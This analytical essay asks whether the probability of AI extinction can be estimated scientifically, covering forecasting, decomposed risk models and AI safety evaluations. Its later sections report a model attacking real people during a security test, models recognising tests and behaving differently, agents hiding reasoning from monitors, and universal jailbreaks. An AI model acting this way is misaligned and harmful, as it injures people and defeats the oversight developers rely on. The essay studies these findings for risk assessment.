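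Even professional forecasters can misinterpret the wording of a question. According to the discussion under its *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute had to correct an early report from its panel. A question had asked people to predict how the panel would later judge AI's progress, but the report treated the answers as the probability of the progress itself.

### What disagreement can show

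Some of these differences disappear once people specify the outcome and the date, but others remain. About one in a thousand forecasts like the sceptics' 0.12 per cent should come true, compared with about two hundred in a thousand like the worried group's 20 per cent. Both groups had studied the same arguments about the same event, so at least one of them must have badly misjudged how likely it is. Most of the people on any list of estimates that runs from 0.01 to 99.9 per cent must also have misjudged it badly, unless they meant very different things by "doom".

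Averaging forecasts doesn't necessarily make them more accurate, because errors cancel out only if people err in different directions. In the tournament, errors partly cancelled out, which made the median forecast considerably more accurate than a typical individual's. But on AI progress, most of the forecasters had erred in the same direction.

Still, experts can disagree about a question that evidence will later help to answer, as they did about how often a reactor would fail to shut down. The tournament's participants disagreed about when AI would win gold at the mathematics Olympiad, which it did in July 2025. Most of the follow-up study's questions will have answers in 2030.

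## Whether the probability of AI extinction is a trans-scientific question

Whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100 is a question of fact that will be settled by 2101. The probability is harder to classify. Weinberg's reactor question was about a rate, the number of catastrophes per reactor-year, which exists even if nobody can measure it. AI extinction has no comparable rate because humanity can go extinct only once. The outcome also won't show whose probability was right. If one forecaster says 1 per cent and another says 20 per cent, they give survival probabilities of 99 and 80 per cent. Survival would therefore be only weak evidence for the first forecast over the second, by a ratio of 1.24 to 1.

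Some probabilities are still better supported than others. The probability of AI extinction would count as a scientific question if feasible research could bring informed people with different starting beliefs to roughly the same estimate. If no such research exists, the question may be unanswerable permanently or only at present, a distinction Brooks draws. It may also be several questions, only some of which are beyond science.

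### No repeated trials and no measured parts

Weinberg grouped low-dose radiation and reactor accidents together because enough time and money would answer both questions. The probability of AI extinction fits this group badly. Testing the effects of low-dose radiation would take eight billion mice, which is too many to breed, but the experiment is clearly defined. The equivalent experiment for AI would be to run the coming century on thousands of copies of the Earth, which no amount of time or money would make possible.

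Researchers can do something like this in a game, though not in the real world. Scott Alexander's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) describes how the Forecasting Research Institute uses Freeciv, a strategy game about building civilisations, to test whether AI systems can predict the effects of a decision. The researchers can load a saved game, change one thing and play on as often as they like, then compare the predictions with the whole range of outcomes.

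Meltdowns were too rare for engineers to estimate the risk by counting them, so they measured how often pumps and valves fail. People who worry about AI also break the path to disaster into steps. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast et al., 2025) sets out the case made by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns against building superintelligent AI. MIRI argues that AI can go well beyond human ability, that such an AI would very likely pursue goals, that the goals would very likely be wrong, and that this would be lethal.

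Someone could give each of the four steps a probability and multiply them, as in an event tree, but there is no record of these steps to base the probabilities on, whereas operators have tested pumps thousands of times. The probability of the whole chain would be 0.8 per cent if each step were given 30 per cent, and 66 per cent if each were given 90 per cent.

Multiplying probabilities can also give the wrong answer when the steps are related. The blogger titotal recalls in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that the election forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2 per cent chance of winning the Republican nomination in 2015. Silver had divided the contest into six stages and given Trump an even chance of surviving each. Trump won, and titotal suspects that a candidate who survived the early stages had much better than even odds in the later ones.

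An incomplete list of failures is a problem for AI as it was for reactors. The estimate will be too low if the analyst overlooks a way for AI to kill everyone, and too high if the analyst overlooks a way for people to notice the danger and recover.

AI also changes faster than evidence about it accumulates. A reactor built in 1975 might still have been running in 2012, so its operating record remained useful. Evidence about AI can go out of date much sooner, and Ajeya Cotra (2026) gives an example in *Science and speculation*. Her colleagues at METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, ran a randomised trial which found that the AI tools of early 2025 seemed to make experienced programmers slightly slower. When they tried to study the tools of late 2025, the experiment failed because programmers didn't want to be assigned to do their normal tasks without AI, so they dropped out or changed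 what they worked on.

### Dependence on what people decide

The probability of AI extinction fits best in Weinberg's second group, questions about what particular people will do. A few company heads and governments will decide how fast to build more capable systems and which precautions to take. Predicting their decisions is like predicting what Khrushchev would do in 1962.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who co-wrote *The Problem* and the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, object to p(doom) for this reason. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the book's website, recommends giving several probabilities, each for a different response by society. A person may have a high p(doom) because they think the world can't prevent a catastrophe, or because they think it can but won't. If everyone mistakes the second belief for the first, people may give up on preventing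 a disaster they could have stopped.

The arithmetic shows how much a single number can hide. Let X be extinction, and suppose there are only two possible responses, in which governments either agree to slow AI down or let companies race. Then:

P(X) = P(X | slow) × P(slow) + P(X | race) × P(race)

Suppose two people agree that the risk of human extinction from AI is 2 per cent if governments slow AI down and 40 per cent if companies race. One thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that governments will agree to slow it down, and the other thinks 10 per cent. The first arrives at an extinction probability of 5.8 per cent and the second at 36.2 per cent, although they disagree only about politics.

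Stating the two conditional probabilities separately is therefore more informative, but it doesn't tell a government what slowing AI down would achieve. For example, governments might agree to slow down only after an alarming accident, and the world would then be more dangerous than average for reasons the agreement didn't cause. Alexander describes this problem for forecasts in general. He adds that AI forecasters did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier.

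Climate scientists can partly address such problems by estimating warming for a world that makes no effort to cut emissions. A reader commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* pointed out that AI has no such baseline. A company that wants to sell its AI has to make it do what customers ask, so some work on control happens even if nobody is thinking about extinction.

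### Values in the definition of catastrophe

Choosing which outcome to estimate falls into Weinberg's third group, questions of value. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* quotes two estimates made in 2023 by Paul Christiano, who invented one of the main methods for training chatbots. He gave a 20 per cent chance that most humans would die within ten years of the arrival of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete, and a 46 per cent chance that humanity would have "irreversibly messed up our future" within the same period.

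The second figure is more than twice the first, and interpreting it requires a view about what makes a future good. If people lived long, comfortable lives while AI systems made every important decision, some would call that a catastrophe and others a success. People have to agree on which futures to count before they can estimate the probability, and forecasting skill gives nobody special authority over that choice.

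Weinberg's third sense of "trans-scientific" hardly applies to the probability of extinction from AI, because extinction needs much less interpretation than broader outcomes do. It applies strongly to the probabilities of those broader outcomes, which people often report in place of an extinction probability.

### Three ways to support a number

Narayanan and Kapoor, two computer scientists, argue that a forecaster has only three ways to convince a sceptic. The forecaster can count similar past events, calculate the answer from a theory, or ask people to trust a personal judgement. They think all three fail for AI extinction.

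The first way needs a reference class, the set of past cases used to estimate how often something happens. Insurers have a good one for car accidents, and their estimates might vary by 20 per cent depending on which drivers they count. Choosing one for a political event is harder. The forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock suggested that a Greek exit from the euro could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. For AI, people have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these is relevant to whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

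Even thousands of relevant cases may not be enough to estimate the probability of extinction. Titotal discusses a study of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years, in which the number of deaths followed a regular curve. Extending that curve to the whole human population gives a 3 in a billion chance of extinction by terrorism in the next 50 years. But if the true curve bends down slightly, the probability could be a thousand times lower. The curve's slope also changed a great deal during the 50 years studied. Deaths caused by AI so far would make a far smaller sample, and they would be evidence about present systems, while the worry is about future ones.

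A tested theory can make up for a lack of past cases, as it did when physicists ruled out that a nuclear bomb would ignite the atmosphere. Narayanan and Kapoor find no comparable theory for AI. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power human-level AI would need by assuming that it must do about as many calculations as a brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this assumption much shakier than the physics of asteroids. It also can't be used to determine whether people would lose control of such an AI.

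That leaves personal judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor read the reasons that participants in the 2022 tournament gave for their forecasts, and found scenarios but almost no quantitative models of how powerful AI would lead to disaster. In one scenario, an AI cools the planet because computers run faster in the cold, and accidentally wipes out humanity. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to such speculation, but they deny that it makes a forecaster's hunch more credible than anyone else's. In their view, a forecaster's judgement still has to rest on cases or a theory, and appealing to judgement only lets the forecaster avoid explaining which ones.

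They are right that nothing yet justifies a precise figure, but weak evidence can still be useful. Titotal gives the example of someone who has never looked up the population of Tanzania but still knows it is more than ten and less than a trillion, and can narrow the range further by thinking about other countries. This works less well for probabilities, because a chance of one in a thousand and a chance of one in a trillion can feel much the same.

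Ignorance does not justify a moderate number either. Titotal imagines a man who knows nothing about volcanoes and, trying to be humble, gives a 5 per cent chance of a giant eruption at Yellowstone in the next 50 years. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, so his guess is about 700 times too high.

Ignorance about the probability of AI extinction may not be permanent. Narayanan and Kapoor call their argument empirical and write that "theoretically this could change in the future", though they don't expect it to. Their argument therefore supports treating the question as trans-scientific at present.

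### Two forecasters, one of whom never goes below 1 per cent

Narayanan and Kapoor think a good track record on other questions can't justify trusting forecasters' unexplained predictions about rare events. They support this claim with a thought experiment about two forecasters, F and G.

Two forecasters, F and G, predict events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F knows each probability and reports it. G knows them too but never reports less than 1 per cent, so G exaggerates every rarer risk. The logarithmic score grades each forecaster by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what actually happened. How many forecasts would it take before F had a 95 per cent chance of outscoring G?

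Narayanan and Kapoor answer that it would take about a hundred million, or about a trillion with the Brier score, which uses squared errors. They conclude that exaggeration of small risks is "simply empirically undetectable".

Narayanan and Kapoor's calculation assumes that F and G forecast different events. Each score then depends mostly on luck, because an event with an even chance brings the same penalty whichever way it turns out, while an event with a 90 per cent chance brings a very small penalty if it happens and a large one if it doesn't. F's average advantage of 0.000025 per forecast is tiny by comparison. They also worked only with orders of magnitude. With the constants included, their design needs about 2 billion forecasts from each forecaster.

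But an organiser could give both forecasters the same events and compare their scores on each one. F and G report the same number whenever the true probability is 1 per cent or more, so their scores on those events are equal however the events turn out, and only the rarer events can affect the comparison.

Let p be the true probability of such an event and ε the lowest number G will report, here 0.01. If the event doesn't happen, F scores better than G by about ε − p. If it does happen, F scores worse by ln(ε/p). Weighting these by how likely they are, and averaging over all values of p, gives F's expected lead per event:

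∫₀^ε [(ε − p) − p ln(ε/p)] dp = ε²/2 − ε²/4 = ε²/4

The variance of the lead comes almost entirely from the few rare events that happen:

∫₀^ε p [ln(ε/p)]² dp = ε²/4

After N events, F's expected lead is Nε²/4, with a standard deviation of √(Nε²/4). For F to be ahead with 95 per cent probability, the expected lead must be about 1.645 standard deviations. Solving for N gives:

N = 4 × 1.645² / ε² = 10.8 / ε²

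For a floor of 1 per cent, that is about 108,000 events, roughly a thousandth of Narayanan and Kapoor's figure. Most of those events don't help distinguish F from G, because the two disagree about only one in a hundred. If the organiser chose only events with true probabilities below 1 per cent, the expected lead and the variance per event would both be ε/4, and the number needed would be 10.8/ε, or about 1,080.

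These figures are slightly too low, because the normal approximation behind the 1.645 is poor for small counts and only about five of the rare events would happen. An exact calculation gives about 140,000 events in general and 1,400 if all are rare. A simple check confirms the second figure. G gives each of the 1,400 events a probability of 1 per cent, but their true probabilities average half a per cent, so about 7 will happen. If G's numbers were right, we would expect 14, and there would be only about a 3 per cent chance of 7 or fewer.

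The Brier score does about as well when the events are shared. By the same approximation, it needs around 80,000 events instead of a trillion. Detecting gross exaggeration takes even fewer. If G gave a 1 per cent chance to events whose true chance was one in a million, about 300 events would be enough, because if G were right, the chance that none of them would happen is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent.

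### What a track record still can't show

Collecting 1,400 rare events with known outcomes is realistic, particularly now that machines can do the forecasting. According to Alexander, AI forecasters equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions and can answer far more of them at little cost. The organiser would have to choose events that don't share a cause, or a single surprise could decide the result.

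A good record on those events would still be little evidence of skill at forecasting AI extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster with an excellent record on elections who announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. Nobody should believe the announcement, because skill at forecasting elections doesn't carry over to forecasting alien landings. Similarly, someone who judged 1,400 bankruptcies, earthquakes and coups perfectly might be no better than others at judging the risk from superintelligent AI. This is the reference class problem again, applied to the forecaster instead of the event, and adding more unrelated forecasts won't solve it.

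Forecasting skill doesn't seem to carry over even to the progress of AI. Alexander calls the field an anomaly because forecasters using techniques that work elsewhere have underestimated its progress every year. In the summer of 2026, top forecasters gave AI a 5 per cent chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous mathematics problems, before the end of the year, and it had solved one by November.

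Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that scoring rules lead forecasters to give high estimates. Someone who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens gets an infinitely bad logarithmic score, while exaggerating a small risk barely worsens the score. A forecaster who isn't sure whether a risk is 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000 should therefore report a number near the top of the range.

This is true, but it isn't a bias. If the two possibilities are equally likely, the chance of the event is the average of its chances under each, about 1 in 200. Likewise, someone who is equally likely to be drawing from either of two urns should bet using the average of the two urns' chances.

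### Why people use probabilities anyway

Forecasters reply that the alternative to a number is usually a vague word. A person who calls a risk "negligible" is also making a forecast, but nobody can tell how low a probability they mean or check the forecast later. Numbers let readers see how far two people disagree and whether either has changed their mind.

They can also be useful for events with few close precedents. In mid-December 2021, participants on the forecasting website Metaculus put the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 at 34 per cent. Their estimate rose to 45 per cent by late January and 70 per cent on 11 February, while some newspapers and magazines were still saying an invasion was unlikely. Russia invaded on 24 February.

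One success proves little, and the invasion was easier to forecast than AI extinction. Wars have happened before, observers could watch troops gather at the border, and the outcome was known within weeks. Still, the example shows that a group's probability can carry information about an event with no obvious reference class, but only when there is evidence that would look different if the event were coming.

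A more general defence comes from the Bayesian view of probability, according to which every decision implies a probability, whether or not anyone states it. Suppose a government refuses to spend $10 billion on a measure that would halve the risk of AI extinction. If it values each of 8 billion lives at $1 million, avoiding extinction is worth $8,000 trillion. Halving a risk of p is then worth p/2 × $8,000 trillion, which is less than $10 billion only if p is below 1 in 400,000. Officials who refuse are acting as if the probability is that low, even if they say they have no idea what it is.

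The calculation assumes that the officials weigh costs against expected benefits and believe the measure would work. They may have refused because they doubted it would work, or because they thought it violated someone's rights. Weinberg's engineers made parts thicker than necessary without stating a probability. And even if a decision implies a probability, having to choose doesn't give anyone new evidence about AI. The Bayesian argument explains why people need a number but doesn't make that number scientific, so it is compatible with all three readings of the question.

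The same reasoning applies to those who distrust the probability estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. Their prediction also concerns an unprecedented situation, so by their own standard it needs a reference class or a tested theory.

### Whether science could catch up in time

Cotra strongly disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about the danger of AI, but she has more sympathy for them than most people who share her worries do. She compares science to a court, which excludes rumours about a defendant even when they are informative. Scientists likewise admit only certain kinds of evidence, so that people who began with different beliefs can agree on the result. She fears that governments that relaxed these standards would be more likely to ban vaccines than to write well-designed rules for AI.

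The drawback is delay. In 1896, the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius estimated how much carbon dioxide from human activity would warm the planet. Cotra dates the scientific consensus to about 80 years after that estimate, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) published its first report 94 years after it. She thinks a similar delay with AI has a serious chance of killing everyone.

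She still believes that scientists could reach a consensus in time. Ten or fifteen years ago, people argued about whether anyone would build AI agents or connect them to the internet. Those arguments are over. Researchers can now study thousands of cases in which agents lied, cheated or worked around safeguards, and faster AI progress also produces evidence faster.

This partly supports calling the question unanswerable at present. Cotra hopes for a consensus strong enough to justify serious technical standards, but she doesn't expect evidence as solid as that showing smoking causes lung cancer. Scientists could agree that a certain kind of system is too dangerous to release without agreeing on whether the chance of extinction is 2 per cent or 20 per cent.

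Researchers would also need some way to reach agreement. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) argues that AI research lacks the institutions for this and proposes that NeurIPS, one of the field's leading conferences, run trials that draw on the IPCC's experience. But the IPCC summarises existing research and can't speed up new research, which is the harder problem with AI.

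### Predicting the outcome without the path

Yudkowsky and Soares hold that theory can predict whether AI will cause human extinction, even though nobody can predict how events will unfold. *The Problem* concludes that if researchers build superintelligent AI with anything like present understanding or methods, "the expected outcome is human extinction".

We can sometimes predict an outcome without knowing the steps that lead to it. A beginner who plays chess against a champion can't say which move will lose the game but can be nearly certain of losing. If theory supported the claim about AI equally well, it would provide Narayanan and Kapoor's second kind of justification, and the question would be scientific.

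But people know what happens to beginners because champions have beaten so many of them, and no comparable record exists for superintelligent AI. Superior ability also leads to defeat only if the two sides' goals conflict, and the disputed part of the argument is whether AI systems would have goals incompatible with human survival.

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* offers too little evidence for the claim in its title. They run Mechanize, a company that wants to automate work with AI, so they have a stake in the answer. They dispute the book's comparison of AI training to evolution, which favoured genes that helped people to reproduce but produced people who use contraception. They reply that evolution could shape minds only coarsely, through genes, whereas training adjusts an AI system's parameters directly.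 They also point out that developers have made successive models safer by finding and fixing faults.

Defenders of the book answer that success with weak systems doesn't settle what happens with the first system able to overpower humanity, because nobody could correct a mistake with that one. This is a serious point, but the charge of unfalsifiability is also strongest here. Bad behaviour in today's systems can be evidence for the theory only if good behaviour counts at least slightly against it.

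A Lawfare review of the book notes that Yudkowsky is as pessimistic as he was in 2022, when he called survival "unattainable", even though AI has changed a great deal since then. This isn't necessarily stubbornness, since good and bad news may have cancelled out. It would be easier to judge if Yudkowsky and Soares specified what developments in the next few years would make them more hopeful.

The theory is falsifiable in the strict sense. If someone built a superintelligent AI with present methods and humanity flourished, the theory would be wrong. But nobody who takes it seriously would want to run that test, and if the theory is right, nobody would be left to record the result. The opposite claim, that such systems would be safe, also can't be tested before someone builds one. Neither side can use the lack of a test as evidence for its conclusion.

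Parts of the theory are easier to check. *The Problem* says it would be moderately surprising if AI more capable than any human were still two decades away. Experiments can test whether training gives systems goals that their developers didn't intend. But knowing how far results from weaker systems apply to much stronger ones would itself require a theory.

Governments also need much more than a correct prediction of the outcome. Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, another review of the book, argues that different stories of how AI might take over lead to substantively different research and policies. Risk assessment was useful for reactors mainly because it showed engineers which parts to fix. A theory that predicts the outcome but not how it would come about can't offer that kind of guidance, although it can support the simplest policy, which is not to build the AI.

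### Replacing one question with several

Two of the main critics now hold a position closer to Cotra's than the 2024 essay might suggest. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe advanced AI as transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. They also take seriously the possibility of recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates the research that produces better AI, and have founded an organisation whose work will include testing for it.

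In early tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading AI agents produced. The researchers plan to repeat the tests as the agents improve. They treat one step on the path to superintelligence as an ordinary scientific question that is still open, and they don't offer an extinction probability.

They also maintain that how fast people and organisations change will determine how fast AI affects society. A new drug still has to go through clinical trials, for example, however quickly AI discovers it. This argument is persuasive about the ordinary use of AI but less reassuring about loss of control, because a system acting against its developers' wishes wouldn't have to wait for a regulator's approval. Predicting whether institutions would slow such a system down also partly means predicting what people will do, which is the kind of question Weinberg thought science answers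 badly.

Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, separates claims about the direction of AI, such as that it will do more of the work of AI research, from claims about speed and scale, such as that this will produce superintelligence within a few years. Evidence can establish claims about direction while leaving those about speed and scale open.

The AI extinction question then divides roughly as follows:

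| Part of the question | What could settle it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Can AI take over AI research? | Repeated tests on open-ended research | Scientific, still open |
| Do present training methods produce unintended goals? | Experiments on existing systems | Scientific, still open |
| Would the same methods fail in a system able to overpower humanity? | A tested theory of how results carry over from weaker systems | Trans-scientific at present |
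| What will companies and governments do? | No known method | Probably trans-scientific permanently |
| Which outcomes short of extinction count as catastrophes? | Agreement about values | Not a question of fact |

So the question is only partly trans-scientific, but a single probability of AI extinction is usually as uncertain as the most uncertain estimate behind it. In the example of the two people who disagreed about politics, even with perfect knowledge of AI, one would still have estimated about 6 per cent and the other 36.

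Politics mattered, however, only because the risk differed so much between the two responses. If research showed that the risk was below one in a million whether or not companies raced, the total risk would also be below one in a million, and nobody would need to predict what governments will do. The atmosphere question came out this way, since no decision about the bomb could make nitrogen burn.

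Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar claim at the other extreme. If they are right, any superintelligent AI built with present methods would almost certainly cause human extinction, and the only thing left to predict is whether people will build one.

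## What tests of AI systems can establish about catastrophe

Nobody can test a catastrophe directly, but a catastrophic loss of control would need several things to happen, and researchers can test some of them. An AI system would have to be able to cause a catastrophe, have a tendency to act that way, and have enough access to do the damage. Its developers' safeguards would then have to fail, and society would have to fail to recover. The chance of all this is a product of five probabilities:

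P(catastrophe) = P(ability) × P(tendency) × P(access) × P(safeguards fail) × P(no recovery)

Researchers have to estimate each probability on the assumption that the earlier conditions hold. If all five probabilities are 10 per cent, the product is 1 in 100,000. But a system able to overpower its developers would probably also be good at hiding its intentions and getting round safeguards. If the chance of such an ability is 10 per cent and each of the other four probabilities is then 50 per cent, the product is 1 in 160. So researchers can't measure how well safeguards work on today's weaker systems and put the result straight into the formula.

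### Ability

Experiments are most informative about this link, because a tester can set a task and see whether the system completes it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has studied more than 30 advanced systems in two years and found extraordinarily fast progress in subjects such as cybersecurity, chemistry and biology.

An AI system that completes a task in a test has shown that it can do it. Failure is weaker evidence that it can't, since the same system might have succeeded with better instructions or tools. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) therefore treat test results as only a lower bound on what a system can do.

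Tests also become too easy. According to a news story on Webull, an investment platform, Anthropic has found that its most concrete task-based tests have begun to "saturate", meaning they no longer register improvements. The company became less confident in its assessment of how far its models could automate AI research.

METR (2026) examined Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release in November 2026. METR thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research, but was uncertain. It found that the model was substantially better than an earlier one at tasks whose results are easy to check. That finding rested mainly on one research task and on what Anthropic told METR in a questionnaire and an interview.

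The *International AI Safety Report 2026* summarises the evidence for governments. More than 100 experts, led by Yoshua Bengio, contributed to it. Governments and international bodies nominated an advisory panel, but the experts writing the report had full discretion over its content. According to heise's news summary, *AI Safety Report 2026*, they found that AI systems have become better at operating autonomously and that a risk of losing control remains. Tests can establish that improvement but not how close it brings the severe loss of control the report describes, which may be partly why experts disagree so much about its likelihood.

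### Tendency

Researchers study how a system tends to act by putting it in a situation where it could work against its developers and counting how often it does. For example, AISI simulates an AI company in which a model helps with safety research that it could sabotage. AISI has run these simulations on pre-release versions of two Anthropic models.

Misbehaviour in a test can establish that a tendency exists. In July 2026, during an AISI cybersecurity test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulation and found that the model often behaved this way (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). Models from other companies showed similar but less prominent problems.

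Good behaviour is harder to interpret. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) sets out four claims that a developer should be able to make about whether a model would undermine its developers' control:

- Training did not reward it for doing so.
- Strong tests suggest that it has no such tendency.
- It never tried to do so while the company was using it internally.
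- Monitors would detect any reasoning about doing so.

Only one of these claims is mainly about test results. The others depend on knowledge of the training process, records of actual use and the quality of the monitoring.

### Access, safeguards and recovery

Companies and their customers decide how much access to give an AI system. Researchers can find out what access present systems have and simulate what a system might do with more. But no test can show how much access companies will give future systems.

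Safeguards are much easier to test. AISI's experts try to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way round a model's safety rules. The British government reports in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* that the time the experts needed rose roughly 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours. They still found a way past the safeguards of every system they tested.

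That result is mostly about people misusing AI. Loss of control depends more on whether developers would notice a system acting against their wishes, and AISI's measurements of this are less encouraging. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains that developers typically have one AI system monitor another by reading its actions and written reasoning. The monitor can't read reasoning that the system doesn't write down.

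AISI used mathematics problems to test how much models can do without writing down any working. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model had managed only problems that would take about six. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially against misbehaviour that is hard to hide or requires long reasoning.

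*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) concludes that many of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than AISI expected. AISI's earlier forecast, in *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues), relied partly on judgement and drew on interviews with 25 experts and a literature review. AISI's later measurements show that experiments can check at least some expert predictions about safeguards within months.

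Experiments are least informative about whether society would recover from an AI catastrophe. Governments can rehearse emergencies and study how people dealt with past disasters, but those disasters didn't involve an adversary more capable than the people responding. Small AI accidents might reveal how quickly institutions react, but they would also change how institutions prepare for later ones, as meltdowns changed how engineers built reactors.

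### What a clean record proves

Suppose a system completes n test runs without a single failure. If it fails with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. A thousand runs without a failure give an upper bound of 3 in a thousand, and a million give 3 in a million.

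Even the lower bound may not be very reassuring for a popular system. Suppose customers run it 100 million times a day. A thousand clean tests would be compatible with up to 300,000 failures a day, and a million with up to 300. Bringing the bound down to one failure a day would take 300 million clean tests. As with radiation, no finite number of tests can prove the system harmless.

The runs also have to be independent. Suppose a tester puts a system through 100 situations ten times each, and the system always behaves the same way in a given situation. The tester has 1,000 clean runs but only 100 independent ones, so the bound is 3 per cent.

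The bound also assumes that the tests are a random sample of the situations the system will meet in use. Suppose one situation in 1,000 is of a kind the testers never thought of, and the system always fails in it. The system could pass a million tests and then fail once in every 1,000 uses, more than 300 times the bound. The bound would still be correct for the kinds of situations tested, but more tests of the same kind would lower it without covering the situations the testers missed.

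### Systems that can recognise a test

A system that recognises tests might behave well only during tests. 凤凰网 reported that in one of AISI's tests before the release of Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered in 96 per cent of runs whether it was being evaluated.

Suppose a model always behaves well when it considers that it might be in a test, and never considers this in ordinary use. Only 4 per cent of its test runs would then be informative. Out of 1,000 clean runs, 40 would count, and the upper bound on its failure rate in use would rise from 0.3 to 7.5 per cent. If it recognised every test, the test runs would provide no upper bound on that rate.

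This is the worst case, because a model that considers whether it is in a test doesn't necessarily conclude that it is, or act differently. It might also consider the possibility just as often in ordinary use, and then the tests would still be representative. The 96 per cent figure is evidence that the problem could be large, but it doesn't measure the problem's actual size.

Anthropic has tried to measure something closer to the effect on behaviour, using a method described in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). An investigator with tools for examining a model's internal states reviews each transcript of an automated audit, and a judge then scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model's awareness of the test influenced a concrete choice it made. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 32 to 36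 per cent for three earlier models.

But cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the change in the model's behaviour. Without that estimate, nobody can correct the test results. The 43 per cent hardly matters if the model is merely more polite when it recognises a test, but is alarming if it refrains from serious misbehaviour.

The effect could even make a model behave worse in tests than in real use. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was attacking were only simulated. But its reasons for thinking so were invalid, and it often attacked even in situations where it answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated. This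 seems right, since a model that mistakes real people for simulated ones is dangerous whatever its intentions.

Anthropic's newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in these tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of being in a test explains the improvement. Running the same tests again can't settle this, because both explanations predict good results. Their predictions differ for situations where a model sees no sign of a test.

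OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists methods other than fixed tests, including monitoring models during training and internal use, simulating how customers will use them, and having auditors try to expose bad behaviour. Records of real use are particularly valuable because they don't depend on a convincing simulation. But researchers can collect them only after a company has given the system real access, and a model may also respond to the monitoring. OpenAI found that its agents wrote down noticeably less reasoning when it told them they were being monitored.

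### What Anthropic's "low" rests on

Anthropic combines such evidence into an overall rating of the risk that a model will cause catastrophic harm by acting against its developers' intentions. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged the risk from the company's models "very low, but not fully negligible". In April 2026 Anthropic still called it very low, "but higher than for previous models". It has since rated the risk from Mythos 5.2 as low rather than very low, according to TrustList's *Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

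Anthropic changed the rating to "low" in August, after companies had disclosed incidents in cybersecurity tests. It attributed the change to "increased uncertainty", so the rating reflects how confident the company is as well as how much danger it sees.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, sets out the argument. The November rating for Mythos 5.2 was an update to it. The argument has eight main claims, which include that:

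- the models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they can use covertly;
- the expected harm from known faults in their goals or behaviour is low;
- severe faults that affect a model's behaviour everywhere, and that nobody has noticed, are very unlikely;
- if such hidden faults do exist, safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe;
- the analysis of possible threats is sufficient.

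The argument depends heavily on the claim that a severe hidden fault is "very unlikely", because the safeguards are considered only "somewhat likely" to contain one. Suppose "very unlikely" means 2 per cent and "somewhat likely" means 60 per cent. The chance that a model has a severe hidden fault and that safeguards would fail to contain it is then 0.02 × 0.4, or 0.8 per cent. If "very unlikely" means 5 per cent, the chance is 2 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they show how much the estimate can depend on what "very unlikely" means.

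Anthropic supports the claim about hidden faults with four arguments, based on experience with earlier models, experiments in which researchers designed training to produce faults, a review of how the company trained the present models, and tests of those models. No argument alone supports a stronger conclusion than "unlikely", and two support only "somewhat unlikely". Together they can justify "very unlikely" if they don't share a weakness. But if models behave better when they recognise a test, both the tests of present models and the experience with earlier ones could be misleading. Anthropic lists this among the limitations of its argument, along with the possibility that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow.

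The claim that the threat analysis is sufficient runs into Weinberg's objection that nobody can prove such a list complete.

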